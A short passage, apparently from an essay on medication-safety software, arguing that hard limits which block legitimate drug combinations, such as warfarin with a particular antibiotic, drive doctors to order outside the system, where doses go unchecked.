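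The calculation assumes that nobody gets around the fixed limit. This is least likely to hold when the limit blocks legitimate work, which can happen whether the software refuses a configuration or makes it impossible to express. Doctors sometimes have good reason to prescribe even a pair of drugs that seems ideal for a fixed limit. Some 300 patients a year still received warfarin and the antibiotic together, though Strom considered this one of the very few interactions shown to matter. If the software had no way to enter the combination, their doctors would have to give up one of the drugs or order it outside the system, where the software couldn't check the dose either.
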